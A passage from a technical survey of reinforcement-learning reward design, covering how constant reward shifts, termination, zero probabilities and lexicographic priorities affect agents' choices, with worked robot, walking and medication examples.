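So adding a constant c adds exactly c times the probability of survival. Milosevic and colleagues use this to enforce a minimum survival probability. The standard method for such a constraint adds it to the objective, weighted by a Lagrange multiplier, which here is the same as adding a constant to every reward.

Under this formula, subtracting the maximum reward can change which policy scores higher. Suppose γ = 0.9. A cautious policy earns 0.5 per step without violations, and a reckless policy earns 1 per step but continues with probability only 0.9 at each step. The reckless policy is alive at T with probability 0.47, so the cautious policy scores higher, 0.50 to 0.47. After subtracting the maximum reward of 1, the cautious policy scores −0.50 and the reckless one 0. Subtracting any constant greater than 0.05 reverses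 the choice.

In their walking experiments, Milosevic and colleagues use a reward of 1 − effort. The constant 1 gives the agent a reason to survive. Without it, the reward is −effort and the best possible score is 0, which an agent could approach by breaking the limits so badly that the process ends almost immediately.

They still derive their algorithms from control as inference, but they don't need to cap the reward at 0. They exponentiate only the reward at T, divided by 1 − γ, and use the result as an unnormalised weight. Since the reward is bounded, the average weight is finite at any temperature. They then use the variational objective with fixed dynamics, so the score depends on expected reward.

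### The cost of decisions after the end

With a reference policy, the variational objective includes a KL penalty. Should an agent keep paying this penalty after the process has ended? Milosevic and colleagues work out both answers:

- With an absorbing state, decisions stop when the process ends, so the penalty at step t counts only if the process has survived that long.
- With virtual termination, rewards stop but the controller keeps acting, so the penalty keeps its ordinary weight of γ^t.

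In both cases the agent receives the penalty for its current action even if the process ends at that step, because it chooses the action before learning whether the process continues.

The choice matters because it can make another constant reward the agent for surviving or for ending the episode. With a uniform reference policy over n actions, the KL penalty for each decision is α × (log n − entropy). The derivation at the start dropped the log n term, which doesn't affect which policy is best when the number of decisions is fixed. Dropping it is also harmless with virtual termination, because the discounted constants have the same sum for every policy. With an absorbing state, their sum depends on how long the agent survives.

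Milosevic and colleagues give a counterexample with one state and two actions. Continuing gives a reward of 0.4 and never ends the process, while stopping gives 0 and always ends it. With γ = 0.9 and α = 1, the best policy continues with probability 0.71. If we drop the constant log 2, that probability rises to 0.98, because the constant no longer offsets the entropy bonus from each further decision.

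The same thing happens in Tolpin's example of an agent that can either take a reward of 1 and finish, or earn nothing and perhaps try again. The agent takes the reward with probability 0.55 under an entropy bonus, but 0.65 under a penalty on KL divergence from a uniform policy.

In practice the effect seems mixed. Milosevic and colleagues compared versions of their absorbing-state algorithm with and without the constant on Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks scored on both reward and unsafe behaviour. The version with the constant did better on the Ant task (2,779 against 1,895) but slightly worse on HalfCheetah (2,608 against 2,722), and both versions kept their scores for unsafe behaviour far below the limit.

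### Walking and safety experiments

In their main experiments, Milosevic and colleagues trained three simulated human bodies with 18, 22 and 90 muscles to walk. The limits covered walking speed, the force of each foot on the ground, joint torques and the share of muscles active at once. They compared virtual termination with Effort Weight Adaptation, an existing method that adjusts the effort penalty throughout training. The table shows the best agreement with human walking data, averaged over three runs, and the number of training steps at which it occurred.

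| Body | Virtual termination | Effort Weight Adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| 18 muscles | 75.9% at 4 million | 75.8% at 20 million |
| 22 muscles | 70.1% at 31 million | 69.3% at 41 million |
| 90 muscles | 62.9% at 21 million | 64.6% at 90 million |

The two methods are about equally realistic. Virtual termination reached its best result sooner and trained more steadily, but Milosevic and colleagues warn against treating the times to the best result as estimates of learning speed. Neither method directly optimises agreement with human data, although the researchers chose the limits for their own method to maximise it.

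Another test on the 22-muscle body gives more direct evidence about the constant. One agent learned from the usual reward of 1 − effort, and a second learned from a constant reward of 1, which makes survival its only goal. The first survived with probability 0.691 and the second with probability 0.683. The second agent also violated the limits more, by an average of 0.111 per step against 0.082 for the first. So the 1 in the usual reward already seems to give the agent about as much incentive to survive as it can use. The test never removed the constant, so it doesn't show how badly an agent would walk without it.

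Rewards in Safety Gymnasium can be negative, so an agent could prefer a violation to avoid later losses. Milosevic and colleagues therefore added 0.1 to every reward during training. After one million steps, at least one of their two algorithms kept the average cost below the limit of 25 on six of the eight tasks. On HalfCheetah, for example, an unconstrained algorithm earned a reward of 8,654 at a cost of 979, while the absorbing-state algorithm earned 2,608 at a cost of 0.2.

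On the other two tasks, CarButton and PointGoal, both algorithms exceeded the limit. With three million steps, the absorbing-state algorithm stayed within the limit on both tasks. On PointGoal it had a reward of 18.1 and a cost of 23.3, but on CarButton its reward was −1.6.

A survival probability is a poor measure of total cost. With λ = 1, a 10% chance of a violation of size 10 and a 10% chance of one of size 1,000 both leave a survival probability of about 0.90, although their expected costs are 1 and 100. Milosevic and colleagues prove that the survival probability determines the total cost when violations follow a particular exponential pattern. HalfCheetah and Ant came closest to that pattern.

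### When the reward is learned

Imitation learning provided earlier evidence that the sign of the reward matters. In adversarial imitation learning, a classifier D estimates the probability that a step came from an expert rather than the learner, and the learner is rewarded for steps that look like the expert's. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, point out that two common rewards differ in sign. The end state implicitly has a reward of 0, so the reward −log(1 − D), which is never negative, encourages long episodes, while log D, which is never positive, encourages short ones.

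Their smallest example has two ordinary states and a goal. The expert goes from the first state to the second and then to the goal. A learner could instead go back from the second state to the first once before finishing. With the positive reward and a perfectly trained classifier, moving from the first state to the second earns a reward of 0.69, going back earns 0, and reaching the goal earns 1.10. At γ = 0.99, the discounted return is 2.44 with the detour and 1.78 on the expert's route, so the learner does better by not copying the expert.

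Kostrikov and colleagues also tried the positive reward with an untrained classifier that gave 0.5 for every step. The learner got 0.69 per step whatever it did, and used no expert data. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, it scored about 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's score and better than a learner that directly copied the expert's actions. A good score on such a task may therefore be weak evidence that the learned reward is good.

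The same positive reward failed completely on robot-arm tasks where the aim was to finish quickly, even with 600 demonstrations. The researchers fixed this by also learning a reward for the end state, which they marked as a separate state that the classifier could recognise. Their algorithm then learned these tasks quickly.

Similar problems arise when an algorithm learns rewards from people's preferences between pairs of short trajectory segments. The usual model gives the probability that a person prefers segment 1 as

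σ(sum of rewards in segment 1 − sum of rewards in segment 2)

where σ is the logistic sigmoid. If the segments have equal length, a constant added to every reward cancels, so the data cannot determine it. For example, a reward of −1 per step until the agent reaches a goal predicts the same preferences as a reward of +1 per step. The first makes the agent hurry to the goal, and the second makes it stay away.

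Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, prove that the usual model may fail to recover a reward equivalent to the true one when episodes can differ in length. They propose that people judge segments by regret, meaning how much worse the actions are than the best available ones. Suppose each step earns −1, and one two-step segment heads straight for the goal while another heads straight away from it. Both segments total −2, so the usual model predicts a 50% preference for each. Their regrets are 0 and 4, so the regret model predicts that people prefer the first 98% of the time. Adding 2 to every reward makes each step worth +1, and the agent then does best by never finishing. If neither segment reaches the goal, the agent can still turn back, so both regrets are 0 and the regret model predicts 50% for each. Under the regret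 model, preference data can therefore distinguish the two rewards. The regret model also predicted people's preferences better than the usual model in a grid-world experiment.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) suggests another remedy, which is to add steps in an absorbing state, with reward fixed at 0, after each episode ends. Segments that end at different times then contain different numbers of ordinary steps, so the constant no longer cancels. The paper suggests that this problem may partly explain why researchers who learn from preferences often make every episode the same length.

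### When is it safe to subtract the maximum?

The answer depends on what determines the length of an episode and on how the agent scores its options.

| Length of the episode | Expected return or variational objective | Conditioning on success |
|---|---|---|
| The same in every run | Safe | Safe |
| Random, with the same chance of ending after every action | Safe | Safe only if the end state is charged too |
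| Affected by the agent's choices | Safe only if the end state is charged too | Safe only if the end state is charged too |

The end-state correction subtracts c for every step by which an episode falls short of a fixed maximum length. With a discount factor γ and no maximum length, an agent that maximises expected return can instead subtract an extra γc/(1 − γ) at its last step, in addition to the usual c. No equivalent single subtraction exists for an agent that conditions on success, so without a maximum length it should keep the original rewards and use unnormalised weights, provided the average weight is finite.

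## Does a probability of zero act as an absolute prohibition?

A probability of zero can mean three different things in these models. In the linear encoding, it represents the lowest reward, which the agent will accept if it gains enough elsewhere. In the exponential encoding, it represents a reward of minus infinity. In a prior over actions, or in a model of how the world changes without control, it means that the event also has probability zero in the posterior. The last two resemble absolute prohibitions, and whether they prevent the event depends on the objective and on what the agent controls.

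### Where the zero appears

The engine example contains a linear zero. Replacing the engine succeeds with probability 0, yet replacing it at high mileage is still the better policy. The zero also depends on the chosen floor. If the manager lowers the floor from −0.5 to −2, replacement succeeds with probability 0.5 and the ranking of policies stays the same.

In the exponential encoding, exp(r/α) is positive for every finite reward, so only a reward of minus infinity gives a probability of exactly 0. Even a reward of −50 gives a probability of about 2 × 10⁻²² at α = 1. Minus infinity is unchanged when we subtract a constant, multiply by a positive number or change the temperature, so this zero doesn't depend on the modeller's choice of scale.

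The third kind of zero is a prior probability of 0. The posterior probability of an action is proportional to its prior probability times the chance of success, so an action with a prior of 0 has a posterior of 0 whatever its reward. Levine assumes a uniform prior over actions but notes that this loses no generality, since the reward can include any other prior. At α = 1, a prior of 10% is equivalent to adding log 0.1, or −2.30, to the reward, and a prior of 0 is equivalent to adding minus infinity. Either one works as a ban on an action because the agent chooses its own actions.

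Outcomes are harder, because the agent usually controls them only in part. Todorov's controller chooses the probabilities of the next states directly, but it must give probability 0 to any next state that has probability 0 under the passive dynamics p. The best choice is

u*(x′ | x) = p(x′ | x) z(x′) / Σ p(x″ | x) z(x″)

where z, the desirability of a state, is the exponential of minus its expected future cost. Suppose state A is 20 units better than state B, the only alternative. If the passive chance of reaching A is one in a million, the controller raises it to 99.8%. If the passive chance is zero, it stays zero however good A is. Todorov adds the rule to stop the controller from jumping straight to the goal, so this zero expresses impossibility and has nothing to do with disapproval.

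In an ordinary planning model, the transition probabilities are beliefs about the world, so setting one to zero does not prohibit the event. A planner whose model gives crashes a probability of zero will crash at least as often as before, because it no longer plans to avoid them.

### A forbidden outcome under the two objectives

Suppose an action leads to a harmless outcome worth 0 or to a forbidden one worth minus infinity, with equal chance. Under the variational objective with fixed dynamics, its value is

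0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (−∞) = −∞

Any positive chance of the forbidden outcome gives the same result, so the agent would accept any finite loss to avoid that chance. Conditioning on success instead gives −0.69, the same score as when the bad outcome was worth −1,000, so the agent takes the gamble to avoid a sure loss of 1.

A violation with probability p carries a penalty of −α log(1 − p), so the agent accepts that risk to avoid a certain loss of c whenever p is below 1 − exp(−c/α). With c = 1, it tolerates a risk of up to 9.5% at α = 10, 63% at α = 1 and 99.995% at α = 0.1. Lowering the temperature α makes the agent choose more reliably between certain rewards, but it also leaves the prohibition with almost no effect when outcomes are uncertain.

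This is because conditioning on optimality assumes that the violation did not happen. Given that every step was optimal, a forbidden outcome has probability 0 under any action that does not make it certain. If the agent starts with equal prior probabilities for the gamble and the sure penalty and then samples from its posterior, it gambles 58% of the time. The real coin is still fair, so the agent commits the forbidden act in 29% of all runs, even though its posterior probability of doing so is zero.

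The same gap appears when risks are repeated. Ten steps, each with a 10% chance of violation, reduce the total reward by only 1.05, about as much as a single sure loss of 1, even though the chance of at least one violation is 65%.

The gap between the two scores is the KL divergence from the agent's trajectory distribution to the exact posterior. Here it is infinite, because a trajectory with probability one half under the true dynamics has probability zero under the posterior.

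Todorov's controller would also incur a penalty of 0.69 if the passive dynamics entered a forbidden state half the time. A forbidden state has a desirability of 0, so the controller gives it probability 0 and incurs a KL penalty of log 2. This controller can change the actual transition probabilities, so the forbidden event never occurs. An agent that conditions on success in an ordinary decision process incurs the same penalty but avoids the event only in its beliefs.

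With deterministic dynamics, both objectives give a violating action a probability of 0, as long as at least one permitted action remains.

### When every plan carries some risk

The strict version of the prohibition can be met only by a plan with exactly zero risk. Suppose a delivery robot must take one of three routes, none perfectly safe.

| Route | Cost in time | Chance of a collision |
|---|---|---|
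| Slow | 5 | 0.0001% |
| Normal | 2 | 0.1% |
| Fast | 0 | 5% |

If a collision is worth minus infinity, all three routes score minus infinity under the variational objective, and so does a fourth route on which a collision is certain. A one-in-a-million risk of collision therefore scores the same as a guaranteed collision, although the modeller who chose minus infinity presumably cared about avoiding collisions more than anything else. Comparing collision risks first and costs second would break the tie, but that is a lexicographic ordering and no longer a single expected reward.

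The problem also spreads to earlier states. If every policy from some state carries a risk of violation, that state has a value of minus infinity, and so does every action that might lead to it. For a robot whose motors are slightly noisy, so that any movement carries a tiny chance of collision, every state can have a value of minus infinity.

The form of a learned policy can be enough to cause this problem. Many neural-network policies end in a softmax, which converts scores into probabilities and assigns every available action a positive probability. If one of those actions certainly violates the prohibition, every policy the network can represent scores minus infinity. The designer can fix this by removing the action from the softmax, which is equivalent to giving it a prior of 0.

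Replacing minus infinity with a finite number restores the ranking but removes the ban. Kandemir and Çelikok's lower bound on action probabilities, described earlier, implies that their standard agents give every action a nonzero probability when preferences are finite. For example, suppose two actions differ only in that one has a penalty of 10. At β = 1, an agent that samples from a softmax takes the penalised action in about 0.0045% of its decisions. Over 10,000 decisions, it has a 36% chance of taking that action at least once.

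Conditioning on success handles unavoidable risk much better than the variational objective does. The slow, normal and fast routes score −5.000001, −2.001 and −0.051, and a certain collision scores minus infinity. Among routes that take the same time, the agent always picks the one with the lowest risk. But it takes too much risk for the time saved, choosing the fast route and accepting a 5% chance of a collision to save 2 units of time.

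### Zeros in a preference prior

An active inference agent in a fully observed world minimises the KL divergence from its predicted outcomes Q to its preferred outcomes C:

Σ Q(o) × [log Q(o) − log C(o)]

If C(o) = 0 for some outcome with Q(o) > 0, that term makes the whole sum infinite. The entropy of the predicted outcomes cannot offset this, because with finitely many outcomes it is at most the logarithm of their number. Under the variational objective, giving an outcome zero probability in the preference prior therefore has the same effect as giving it a reward of minus infinity. In both cases, the objective cannot rank the plans if every plan has some chance of producing a prohibited outcome.

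A modeller can easily set a probability to 0 by accident. If they estimate preferences from the raw frequencies of past outcomes, they give a probability of 0 to everything that has not happened yet, and the agent then treats anything unfamiliar as forbidden.

The exponential prior that Da Costa and colleagues use avoids the difficulty as long as rewards are finite. But in the limit of large β, where they prove that their agent maximises reward, C becomes zero everywhere except on the outcomes with the highest reward. Suppose one action reaches the best state with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.6, and that the only other state is worth one unit less. At any finite β, the agent compares

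0.9β + 0.33 with 0.6β + 0.67

where the second term in each is the entropy. The first action wins once β exceeds about 1.16, and it keeps winning as β grows. If we put the limiting prior into the formula instead, both actions have infinite divergence and neither wins. Da Costa and colleagues' theorem is about the first procedure: it finds the best action at each β and then lets β grow. A programmer who typed in the limiting prior, with its zeros, would not get the behaviour that the theorem describes.

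### What software puts in place of zero

Zeros cause numerical errors even when no plan risks the forbidden outcome. If Q(o) and C(o) are both 0, the term above should count as 0, but ordinary floating-point arithmetic subtracts one infinity from another and returns "not a number". Programmers therefore replace zero with a small positive number before taking logarithms.

pymdp, a Python package for simulating active inference agents, did this in its June 2025 code. A function in the newer part of the package raises any smaller value to about 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶, the rounding precision of ordinary double-precision numbers, and its logarithm is −36.0. Many of the package's basic operations are translations from SPM, a neuroscience toolbox written in MATLAB, and the repository includes MATLAB files for checking the translation. Those files add 10⁻¹⁶ before taking the logarithm, so the logarithm of zero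 becomes −36.8.

If such a floor applies to the preferences, the prohibition becomes a penalty of 36.8 units of log preference. The table compares this with the infinite penalty, assuming the permitted outcome has a log preference of about 0 and α = β = 1.

| Chance of violation | Expected cost, no floor | Expected cost, floor of 10⁻¹⁶ | Cost when conditioning on success |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | Infinite | 0.00004 | 0.000001 |
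| 1% | Infinite | 0.37 | 0.01 |
| 10% | Infinite | 3.7 | 0.11 |
| 50% | Infinite | 18.4 | 0.69 |
| 99% | Infinite | 36.5 | 4.6 |
| Certain | Infinite | 36.8 | Infinite |

With the floor, a gain of one unit of log preference offsets a 2.7% risk of violation. With the entropy bonus, it offsets about 3.1%, because a plan that might go wrong has less predictable outcomes. These numbers follow from the precision of the arithmetic, not from a judgment about how bad the violation is.

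Raising β to make the agent pursue reward more strictly also weakens the prohibition, because the floor's penalty of 36.8 units of log preference is worth only 36.8/β units of reward. At β = 10 the penalty is worth 3.7 units, and the agent will accept a 27% risk of violation for one unit of reward. At the same β, a permitted outcome that is 4 units worse than the best has a log preference of about −40, which is below the floor, so the code treats it almost the same as a forbidden outcome.

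Whether the floor applies to preferences in practice depends on how the package processes them. Documentation for an older version of pymdp describes the preferences as relative log probabilities, which the code puts through a softmax before computing expected utility. The newer version's documentation describes computing expected utility from the preferences but mentions neither a softmax nor a floor. If the code uses finite log preferences directly, the penalty is the number the modeller entered.

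The older version treats its inputs as relative log probabilities, so a zero there does not mean a probability of zero. An example model in the repository gives a rewarding observation a preference of 1, a neutral one 0 and a punishing one −1. After the softmax, their prior probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. Entering 0 to forbid an outcome in this model would therefore give it a higher prior probability than the punishing observation.

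The opposite mistake is also possible, because double-precision arithmetic rounds exp(r) to 0 when the reward r is finite but below about −745. A trajectory of 1,000 steps with a reward of −1 at each step has a success probability of exp(−1,000), which the computer stores as 0. A planner that multiplies probabilities instead of adding their logarithms would therefore rule out an ordinary long task.

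Some planning shortcuts also produce something like a prohibition. Da Costa and colleagues describe one that adds up a plan's expected free energy step by step. If the running total rises well above that of the best plan found so far, the planner assigns the plan an arbitrarily high expected free energy and drops it. This removes plans that look bad on average but does little about rare disasters, because with the floor in place, a one-in-a-million risk adds only 0.00004 to the total. pymdp's inductive planning works backwards from a goal to find the states that can still reach it. It ignores transitions whose probability is below a threshold, which one of the example notebooks sets at 10%.

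### Other ways to state the constraint

Engineers who want an agent to avoid something usually state the constraint in another form. The table applies four common forms to the robot's routes, with expected costs calculated under the true dynamics.

| Constraint | Route chosen | Effect of a one-in-a-million risk |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 100 for a collision | Normal | Costs 0.0001 |
| Chance of a collision at most 1% | Normal | None, because it is within the limit |
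| Expected number of collisions at most 0.01 | Normal 82% of the time, fast 18% | Uses 0.01% of the budget |
| A collision ends all later trips, worth 50 | Normal | Costs 0.00005 |

With a finite penalty M, a collision risk of p lowers a route's value by p × M, so halving the risk halves the reduction. The robot takes the fast route if M is below about 41, the slow route if M is above about 3,003 and the normal route in between. The modeller has to make an uncomfortable but explicit choice about how many units of time a collision is worth. Raising the penalty helps only if the agent maximises expected return or the variational objective. If it conditions on success, a 5% risk never lowers a route's value by more than 0.051, so the robot takes the fast route however large M is.

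A chance constraint limits the probability of any violation and then maximises reward among the plans that meet the limit. It rejects any plan above the limit, however large the reward, and ignores differences in risk among the rest. With a limit of 1%, the robot would choose a 0.9% risk over a 0.1% risk to save one second of travel. The limit must also specify a period, because a robot that accepts a 0.1% risk on each of 1,000 trips has a 63% chance of at least one collision. If the limit is below one in a million, no route qualifies and the problem with the strict prohibition returns, although a solver can at least report that the constraint is impossible to meet.

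A constrained decision process tracks a quantity such as the number of collisions separately from reward and limits its expected total. The best policy may be a random mixture of policies, because a mixture can meet the limit exactly. With a limit of 0.01 expected collisions per trip, the robot takes the fast route on 18% of trips and the normal route on the rest, which lowers its average time penalty from 2 to 1.63.

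Solvers often handle the budget with a Lagrange multiplier, a penalty per unit of the limited quantity that the algorithm adjusts until the budget holds. Here the multiplier settles at about 41 per collision, where the normal and fast routes tie. Once it is fixed, the robot faces an ordinary finite penalty, but the designer has chosen an acceptable risk and let the algorithm work out the penalty. As the budget shrinks, the multiplier rises to about 3,003, and no penalty is large enough to meet a budget below one in a million.

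The expected number of violations differs from the chance of a violation when one run can contain several. For example, a 1% chance of 100 collisions has the same expected number of collisions as a certainty of one. The first is far better under a limit on the chance of any collision, but the two are equivalent under a limit on the expected number. When violations are counted in whole numbers, the chance of at least one is never more than the expected number, so limiting the expected number to 0.01 also keeps the chance of any violation to at most 1%.

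Whichever limit the designer chooses, the planner must check it against the true dynamics. If collisions have a reward of minus infinity, the posterior probability of a collision given success is 0 on every route, including the fast one, so an agent that checked its constraints against that posterior would find them all satisfied.

Termination on violation sets no explicit penalty. The agent loses whatever reward it would have received later, so a violation probability of p lowers its expected reward by p times the value of the future. The survival-based training method of Milosevic and colleagues is a graded version of this. When later trips are worth 50, the robot takes the normal route. On its last trip it has no future reward to lose, so it takes the fast route. If every reward is at most 0, a collision lets the robot escape future losses, as in the earlier walking example. Todorov's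 formulation for problems that end at certain states includes a final cost for the state in which the process stops, and a modeller could use it to penalise a collision directly. A finite final cost is again a penalty that enough reward can outweigh, while an infinite one restores the strict prohibition.

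## Can lexicographic priorities be encoded?

An agent with lexicographic preferences compares options on its highest priority and considers a lower priority only to break a tie. A real-valued score can represent this ranking if there are finitely many outcomes and the agent knows which outcome each option leads to. When options carry risk, no such score can represent the full ranking. This is a problem for every encoding described so far, because each assigns a single number to each policy.

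### Sure outcomes

Suppose a delivery robot cares first about avoiding collisions and second about avoiding delay. Each trip has between 0 and 3 collisions and a delay of between 0 and 100 whole minutes. The score

−101 × collisions − minutes of delay

ranks all possible trips correctly, because one collision costs more than the longest delay. A trip with no collision and a delay of 100 minutes scores −100, while a punctual trip with one collision scores −101. The linear encoding turns these scores into success probabilities of 0.752 and 0.749. The exponential encoding also keeps the order, since exp(−100) is larger than exp(−101).

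If delays have no upper limit, no fixed weight per collision is large enough. The modeller could instead compress the delay, using

−collisions − minutes/(minutes + 1)

Any delay then carries a smaller penalty than one collision. The order of sure outcomes is still right, but the penalty is 0.5 for the first minute of delay and only 0.008 for the whole second hour, which would distort choices between gambles.

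Compression works because collisions come in whole numbers. In 1954 the economist Gérard Debreu showed that no real-valued utility exists when both priorities are continuous. Let safety s and speed v each take any value from 0 to 1, with safety first, and suppose that some function u(s, v) represents the ranking. Each level of safety then has an interval from u(s, 0) up to u(s, 1). These intervals never overlap, because the slowest option at a higher level of safety beats the fastest option at a lower one. Every interval contains a fraction, so each level of safety has a fraction of its own. But all the fractions can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, while the real numbers between 0 and 1 cannot, so there are too few fractions for every level of safety and u cannot exist.

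A computer stores only finitely many numbers, so a weight that encodes the priority always exists in principle, but precision soon runs out. Double-precision numbers can represent every whole number exactly only up to about 9 × 10¹⁵, and combining a billion levels of risk with 10 million levels of cost takes 10¹⁶ distinct values.

### Why three outcomes are enough

For gambles, the problem appears with just three outcomes, in which the robot arrives on time (A), arrives late (B) or has a collision (C). Von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity axiom requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. With utilities of 0 for A, −1 for B and −101 for C, the robot is indifferent between B and a mixture with a 1 in 101 chance of a collision. A larger penalty for C lowers this probability but never to zero.

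A robot that ranks avoiding C first is never indifferent between B and a mixture of A and C. It prefers B if the mixture has any chance of a collision, and it prefers the mixture if there is no such chance, because the mixture is then just A. The standard gamble, which supplied the probabilities for the linear encoding, therefore can't give B a success probability. That probability would have to be less than 1, because B is worse than A, yet greater than every number less than 1.

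Debreu's argument extends this result beyond expected utility. The top priority becomes continuous under risk, because the chance of a collision can be any number from 0 to 1. For each chance p below 1, the robot prefers "C with probability p, otherwise A" to "C with probability p, otherwise B". If a rule represented the robot's preferences by assigning each gamble a real number, the two numbers for each p would bound an interval, and the intervals for different p would not overlap. The real line cannot contain uncountably many such intervals, so no such rule exists, and log E[exp(return)] cannot represent these preferences either.

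A planner with only finitely many policies to compare can still use a large penalty. With the slow, normal and fast routes described earlier, a robot that maximises expected return takes the slow route, which is the safest, once the penalty for a collision exceeds about 3,003. But if we add a route with half the slow route's risk and one more unit of time cost, the penalty must exceed 2 million before the robot takes that new route. The modeller therefore has to know the options before choosing the penalty.

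If the robot conditions on success, no penalty is large enough to produce the lexicographic order at α = 1, so the temperature α must be high as well. With a penalty of 10,000 and α = 100,000, the original slow, normal and fast routes score −5.01, −11.5 and −477, which is the lexicographic order.

### Utility as a list of numbers

Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that an agent who satisfies all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms except continuity still maximises expected utility, but each outcome's utility is a list of numbers. The agent compares options by the expected value of the first number, breaks ties with the second, and so on. Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1989), in *An Overview of Lexicographic Choice Under Uncertainty*, note that with n outcomes the list needs at most n − 1 numbers. They give John Chipman's example of an investor who minimises the chance of ruin and then maximises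 expected wealth among equally safe portfolios.

For the robot, the list could be (−collisions, −minutes). We can rescale or shift either number, as we can with an ordinary utility, but we can also add any multiple of the first to the second. For example, adding 50 minutes for each collision changes no choices, because the robot compares minutes only when expected collisions are equal.

Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, extend Hausner's theorem to sequences of events. They add an axiom under which past events do not affect preferences about the future, and derive

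u(event, then the rest) = r(event) + Γ(event) × u(the rest)

This is Pitis's recursion with a list of rewards in place of r and a matrix in place of Γ. The matrix can discount each priority at a different rate and let future values of a higher priority contribute to the value of a lower one. In general, a single survival probability cannot represent such a matrix.

A stronger axiom about time replaces the matrix with one discount factor γ for all priorities. If γ is below 1, a collision counts slightly less when it happens one step later. Because this difference is at the top priority, the robot would accept any amount of delay to postpone an unavoidable collision by one step. A constant shift can cause similar trouble. If the modeller subtracts even 0.001 from the collision reward at every step, and the robot can affect the length of the episode, finishing early competes with avoiding collisions.

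Shakerinava and colleagues also show that optimal policies under lexicographic rewards keep many useful properties of ordinary optimal policies, unlike those under constraints on expected totals. For instance, the robot never needs to choose its route at random, which it did need to do when it had a budget for expected collisions.

### A prohibition is not a priority

Shakerinava and colleagues state the refusal as a separate axiom, Safety First, under which a gamble with any chance of the unsafe outcome is worse than every gamble without one. Giving that outcome a utility of minus infinity produces the same refusal in an agent that maximises expected return. But it also makes the agent indifferent between all risky options, as it did for the robot's routes, whereas an agent with a lexicographic priority always prefers less risk.

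In *How to Model Lexical Priority*, the philosopher Martin Smith describes a doctor whose patient will die without treatment. Three medications cure the disease, but each may cause a fatal reaction.

| Choice | Chance of death | Expected utility if death is −∞ | Lexicographic utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| First medication | 0.2 | −∞ | (−0.2, 0) |
| Second medication | 0.01 | −∞ | (−0.01, 0) |
| Third medication | 0.00000001 | −∞ | (−0.00000001, 0) |
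| No treatment | 1 | −∞ | (−1, 0) |

If death is assigned minus infinity, the theory permits the doctor to let the patient die, whereas a doctor with lexicographic priorities must choose the third medication. Minus infinity also makes two deaths no worse than one, while lexicographic order ranks two deaths, (−2, 0), below one, (−1, 0).

### Probabilities of different orders

We can keep probabilities in the model by letting some of them shrink towards zero. A ranking function, introduced by the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, gives every event a whole number κ that measures how surprising it is. *Reasoning With Qualitative Probabilities Can Be Tractable* explains that κ = n means a probability of the same order as εⁿ, where ε is a very small number. The rules of probability then become simpler. The rank of "X or Y" is the smaller of their two ranks, because the likelier event dominates the sum.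 The rank of "X and Y" is the rank of X plus the rank of Y given X.

Judea Pearl's *From Conditional Oughts to Qualitative Decision Theory* (1993) combines probabilities of order ε^κ with utilities of order 1/εⁱ. A disaster of order 1/ε² with a probability of order ε contributes an expected loss of order 1/ε, so only the difference between the exponents matters. Pearl's example is the advice to take an umbrella if it is cloudy. Rain without an umbrella is very undesirable, with a utility of order −1/ε. On a cloudy day rain is a serious possibility (κ = 0), so going without an umbrella has rank −1. On a clear day rain has κ = 1, which cancels the 1/ε and leaves an ordinary loss of rank 0.

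In the robot example, suppose ε is about 0.001 and the collision risks on the fast, normal and slow routes have ranks 0, 1 and 2. If a collision has a utility of −1/ε², the routes' expected utilities have ranks −2, −1 and 0, so the robot takes the slow route. But if a collision has a utility of only −1/ε, the normal and slow routes tie at rank 0. Risks of 5% and 10% also have the same rank, as do time costs of 2 and 5. This ordering is coarser than a lexicographic priority because it compares only orders of magnitude.

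It can also fail to give an answer. When an action could lead to a disaster or a triumph of the same order, Pearl calls its utility ambiguous and suggests that a cautious agent treat it as a disaster. A later paper, *An Order of Magnitude Calculus*, builds a more expressive decision theory that partly justifies Pearl's, after some amendments.

For any fixed positive ε, the model contains one ordinary probability, but that probability allows trade-offs between the robot's priorities. The strict ranking appears only in the limit as ε approaches zero, where only the exponents of the probabilities remain.

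### Several probabilities in order

*Lexicographic Probabilities and Choice Under Uncertainty* (Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel, 1991) keeps one ordinary utility function and uses a list of probability distributions. The agent compares expected utility under the first distribution and turns to the second only to break ties.

Their example is a bet on a die. Under the first distribution, each of the six faces has probability 1/6. Under the second, the die lands on one of its 12 edges, each with probability 1/12. One bet pays v dollars if face 1 comes up. The other pays 1 dollar if face 2 comes up or the die lands on an edge. The agent prefers the first bet if v is above 1 and the second if v is 1 or less, because at v = 1 the bets tie under the first distribution and the second bet has the higher expected payoff under the second distribution. No value of v makes the two bets equally good, so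 continuity fails.

This method prioritises some events over others but still gives outcomes ordinary utilities, so it is unsuitable for the robot. Suppose a collision can happen only if a sensor fails, and the modeller puts sensor failure in the second distribution. The robot then chooses the fastest route and considers collisions only if two routes are equally fast, which reverses the intended priorities. If collisions are in the first distribution, the robot trades them off against time as usual.

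The method was originally designed for game theory, where a player may want to treat an opponent's mistake as infinitely unlikely and still have a sensible plan for it. A list of distributions makes this possible because the player can condition on an event that has probability zero under the first distribution.

### Infinitesimal numbers

Blume and colleagues also prove that, when every possible state has positive probability somewhere in the list, one probability with infinitesimal values can replace the list. An infinitesimal ε is positive but smaller than every positive real number. In the die example, each edge could have probability ε/12 and each face (1 − ε)/6. These probabilities can be added, multiplied and divided normally, so given that the die landed on an edge, each edge has probability (ε/12)/ε = 1/12. *Non-Archimedean Subjective Probabilities in Decision Theory and Games* (Hammond,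 1997) gives axioms under which an agent's preferences determine such probabilities uniquely.

With ordinary probabilities, preferences treat two events as independent exactly when the probability of both is the product of their individual probabilities. This equivalence can fail with infinitesimals. Blume and colleagues give an example in which preferences treat two quantities as independent, but no product of probabilities can represent those preferences.

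For the robot, infinitesimal probabilities of events have the same limitation as the list they replace. The robot instead needs infinitesimal differences between utilities. Rizza shows that utility functions with values beyond the real numbers can represent the lexicographic ordering of pairs, which Debreu proved real-valued functions cannot do.

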